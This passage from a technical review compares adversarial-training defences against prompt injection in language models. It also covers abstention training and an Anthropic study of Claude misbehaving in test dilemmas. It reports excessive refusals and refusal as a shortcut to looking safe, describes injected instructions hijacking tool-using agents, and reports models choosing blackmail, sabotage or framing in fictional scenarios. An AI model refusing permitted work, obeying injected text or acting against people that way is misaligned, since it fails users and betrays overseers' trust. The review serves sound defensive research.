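| TRADES | Matching the response given without the injection | Close |
| Extra class for outliers | "I don't know" as a response | Loose |

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A language model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and every layer then computes new vectors, the activations. These are continuous, so training can perturb them instead of the text. If $h(x)$ stands for the vectors at some layer and $g$ for the rest of the network, the min-max objective becomes

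$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied adversarial training to the activations of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The training text stays the same, so only the objective changes.

Perturbing a language model's embeddings uses the same mathematics as perturbing images. An attacker could submit a perturbed image, but a perturbed embedding usually lies between the vectors of real tokens, so training on it may protect the model against inputs that nobody can type. The main argument for this training is that it might also protect against failures whose triggers nobody has found.

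Chen and colleagues tried perturbing embeddings to defend against prompt injection and did not find it effective. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes training on perturbed activations more efficient, but it studies classifiers built on language models and leaves free text to future work. Other methods apply a loss directly to the activations, for example to move them away from the patterns that normally lead to a harmful answer. These methods resemble Shen and colleagues' use of feature subspaces, which also acts on a layer before the output.

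### StruQ and SecAlign

Most defences against prompt injection train on real text. Sizhe Chen led the work on four related ones: StruQ, SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) marks the request and the outside material with reserved tokens, and filters those tokens out of the material so that an attacker can't imitate them. It then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the material contains an extra instruction, taken from elsewhere in the dataset. The target $y^+$ is the response to the real request, and the loss on an injected input $x'$ is the ordinary $-\ln \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x')$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives a response.

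With the defence, hand-written injections succeeded in at most 2% of tests on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, but automatically optimised ones still succeeded in up to 58%. The defence hardly changed the models' usefulness. Llama's responses beat a reference model's in 67.6% of comparisons with the defence and 67.2% without it, while Mistral's won 78.7% with it and 80.0% without it.

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that the ordinary loss trains a model to make the good response more likely, but not to make the attacker's response less likely. In a classifier with two labels, making "dog" more likely makes "cat" less likely. A language model has so many possible responses that this link almost disappears. If the good response and the one the attacker wants each have a probability of 0.01, training can double the first by taking probability from the other 98%, and leave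 the second unchanged.

SecAlign therefore gives the model a bad response $y^-$ as well, which is the answer to the injected instruction. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that rewards a model for preferring one response to another. Let $m_\theta(x) = \ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \ln\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ be the strength of that preference, and $m_0$ the same quantity for the model before defensive training. The loss is

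$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[m_\theta(x') - m_0(x')\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. On two models that had already learned to follow instructions, the strongest optimised injections succeeded in 27% and 45% of tests with StruQ, and in 1% and 8% with SecAlign.

Was this the effect of the loss? The SecAlign paper reports no disparity in dataset usage, and both methods draw on Cleaned Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses. But the published recipes turn that collection into rather different examples:

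| | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Examples without an injection | At least 50% | None |
| Simple injections | Up to 25% | 90% |
| More elaborate injections | Up to 25% | 10% |
| Target responses | One good | One good, one bad |
| Share of weights trained | All | Under 0.5% |

The bad response is also additional training data, although it comes from the same collection. The comparison is good evidence for SecAlign as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer by comparing three preference losses on Llama-7B. One kind of optimised attack succeeded in 9%, 15% and 34% of tests, while usefulness stayed within about 1.5 points. The safest loss took five times as much computation as DPO, the second safest.

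A low attack success rate can also be misleading. On SEP, a broader benchmark, injections succeeded up to 2.1% of the time against StruQ and up to 11.0% against SecAlign. But the StruQ model often failed to answer the real request too, so its responses won only 18.9% of comparisons with those of the undefended model. SecAlign's responses won 46.6%, close to the 50% that would mean equal quality.

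### Changing one thing at a time

SecAlign had a similar problem on harder tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama-3.3-70B with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks with tools such as email. The undefended model completed 59.8% of the ordinary tasks, and the SecAlign version completed 6.2%. Meta-SecAlign keeps the DPO loss but changes the training examples in two ways. SecAlign always put the injection at the end, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it came from the user. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning. It also takes its target responses from the model itself instead of an old dataset.

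| Injection position | Source of target responses | Ordinary tasks completed | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| End only | The model itself | 15.5% | 0% |
| Varied | Old dataset | 15.5% | 0% |
| Varied | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Varied | The model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The 84.5% is higher than the undefended model's score because training also removed two unrelated faults in how this model called its tools. Still, the table shows that with the loss fixed, the training examples can determine whether a defended model is usable. Outlier exposure has the same weakness when its outliers differ only superficially from familiar inputs.

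SecPO changes both the data and the loss. Attacks that adapt to the defence still got past Meta-SecAlign in most tests, so Chen and colleagues trained on stronger injections. Before each update, an automated search chooses the strongest of 240 candidates against the current model, which is a rough version of the inner maximum in image training. Their new loss replaces a single term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}} = -\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[m_\theta(x') - m_0(x)\big]\Big)$$

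DPO compares the new model with how the undefended model behaves on the injected input, while SecPO compares it with how the undefended model behaves on the clean input $x$. Suppose the undefended model's preference for the good response is 100 on the clean input and −20 with the injection. Once training has raised the new model's preference under injection to 40, the DPO loss is 0.002 and further training on it barely changes the model. The SecPO loss is still 6.0, and training on it continues to raise the preference until it is well past 100.

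For any one example, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. This change of loss therefore gives more weight to the examples on which an injection most affects the undefended model. The change can again be described as one to either the data or the loss, although the weights shift as the model learns, so no fixed dataset could reproduce them.

The results come from three adaptive attacks that played no part in training:

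| Injections in training | Loss | Success, Llama-3.1-8B | Success, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | DPO | 85–95% | 90–94% |
| Strong | DPO | 24–32% | 7–61% |
| Strong | SecPO | 7–12% | 2–13% |

Both changes helped a great deal, and average usefulness on six benchmarks moved by less than a point in either model. The table covers only one order of adding the changes, so it doesn't show how the new loss would perform with weak injections.

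The Qwen model trained on stored injections that the search had found against the Llama model. Unlike many adversarial images, these injections stayed useful when the weights changed, presumably because they are readable instructions rather than patterns fitted to one network. The transfer wasn't perfect, since with DPO one attack still succeeded in 61% of tests on Qwen, compared with 29% on Llama.

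*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) varied the training signal and kept the source of the examples the same. DPO and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) score a response as a whole, which is a poor fit for a response that answers the user properly and then obeys the injection in its last sentence. SecOPD scores each token by comparing the probability the defended model gives it with the probability the original model would give it if the injection were absent. If the defended model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the original gives it 0.0001, the feedback is $\ln(0.0001/0.5) = -8.5$. If the two probabilities are equal, the feedback is zero.

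| Training | Adaptive attack succeeded | Fixed attack succeeded, AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| DPO (Meta-SecAlign) | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| GRPO | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

This is the method most similar to TRADES, because the target for an attacked input is a prediction on the clean input. Unlike in TRADES, that prediction comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so training can't change it.

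Better examples also helped with a second loss. When Chen and colleagues reran SecOPD with their stronger injections and changed nothing else, the success rate of one adaptive attack fell from 86.7% to 34.4%.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare here too. For Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3.6-27B, three of these papers report success rates of 2.9%, 6.4% and 28.9% for fixed injections on SEP. They measure success differently, which may explain part of the spread.

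### What the laboratories report

Google DeepMind used adversarial fine-tuning in developing Gemini 2.5. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the team generated varied conversations involving tools, added injections that had succeeded against the model, and paired them with target responses that carried out the user's request. To get those responses, they put a warning in the model's prompt and kept only the cases in which it ignored the injection. They then fine-tuned the model to respond the same way without the warning.

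Attacks succeeded about 47% less often on average against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0, but the drop varied widely. In a calendar task that the training data left out, one attack's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero, while another's fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Restoring the warning on top of the fine-tuning cut that 94.6% to 6.2%. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning. On a stored set of attacks made for Gemini 2.0, success dropped from 92% to 18%, so testing with only those attacks would have made the defence look much better than it was.

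The fine-tuned model matched other leading models on a public ranking based on people's preferences. This suggests that the model is still useful, but it doesn't show what the same model would have scored without the defence.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) deal more directly with refusals in *IH-Challenge*, pointing out that a model can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut to looking safe. They used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow trusted instructions over less trusted ones, and generated new adversarial examples during training. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and helpfulness on general safety tests improved.

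Some models still take the shortcut of refusing too often. Chen and colleagues tested tool-using models on 60 ordinary tasks from AgentDyn. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and they traced much of Opus's shortfall to excessive refusals. Their own defended Qwen model completed 71.7%, the same as before its defense training.

### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

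The uniform target of outlier exposure doesn't work for free text, because a model that gave every possible next token the same probability would write gibberish instead of admitting ignorance. The nearest counterpart is the extra class. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) describes two versions of it. One adds "unsure" as the target response to whole questions, which changes the data. The other gives the model a rejection token and moves probability to it wherever the next token of an answer is unreliable, which changes the objective.

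The parallel is loose because a question that rests on a false assumption or leaves out a necessary fact can look like any answerable question. Some questions are unanswerable only for a particular model, because it never learned the fact. A picture of an airplane is an outlier for every cat-and-dog classifier, but the right training target for a question about a minor historical figure may differ between language models.

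Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this behaviour. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that the leading models of the time struggled to abstain on most of its datasets, and that reinforcement learning on checkable answers made abstention worse.

Targeted training helps, but often with serious side effects. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models fine-tuned with Trust-Align. The smaller model's rate of correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Other models correctly answered 65.7% of the answerable questions it skipped, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions, so the skipped questions were only slightly harder than average. The model had mostly learned to answer less often, and had become only slightly better at recognising when to answer.

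A more elaborate objective has not clearly solved this. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a small model both for abstaining and for correctly explaining what makes the question unanswerable. The paper reports that the model became better at abstaining and kept its ability to answer. On the questions in *DeclineCraft*, however, the same model scored 44.9% overall, while the model it was trained from scored 49.1%, largely because it declined questions that other models answered correctly. The later test deserves more weight because its questions came from outside the original study.

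A model's learned behavior can also depend on a cue in the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. Without that instruction at test time, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through fine-tuning carries over poorly to new subjects.

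### Choosing examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far training carries over when the problem is a model's own conduct. The tests put Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The study raises the same question of which examples to train on, though it uses neither adversarial training nor outlier exposure.

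Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the assistant's choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

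A very different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, did better. It achieved the same improvement on the test with 3 million tokens as the larger set of test-like cases did with 85 million, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, also lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither was aimed at the test scenarios.

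The advice dataset's inputs were unlike the test, but its responses were also better, because Claude had rewritten each one to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The evidence is therefore stronger for using good target responses than for using inputs unlike the test. Meta-SecAlign also supports this, since changing only the source of its target responses made a large difference to usefulness.

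Training on examples similar to the test can also help. SecPO's strong injections resemble the attacks it has to resist, and they helped against attacks that were not in the training data. The danger is that a test may no longer reveal problems once a model has trained on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it hides misbehaviour without removing much of it. Outlier detection has the same problem when the auxiliary and test outliers come from the same source, as they did for the Tiny ImageNet classifier.
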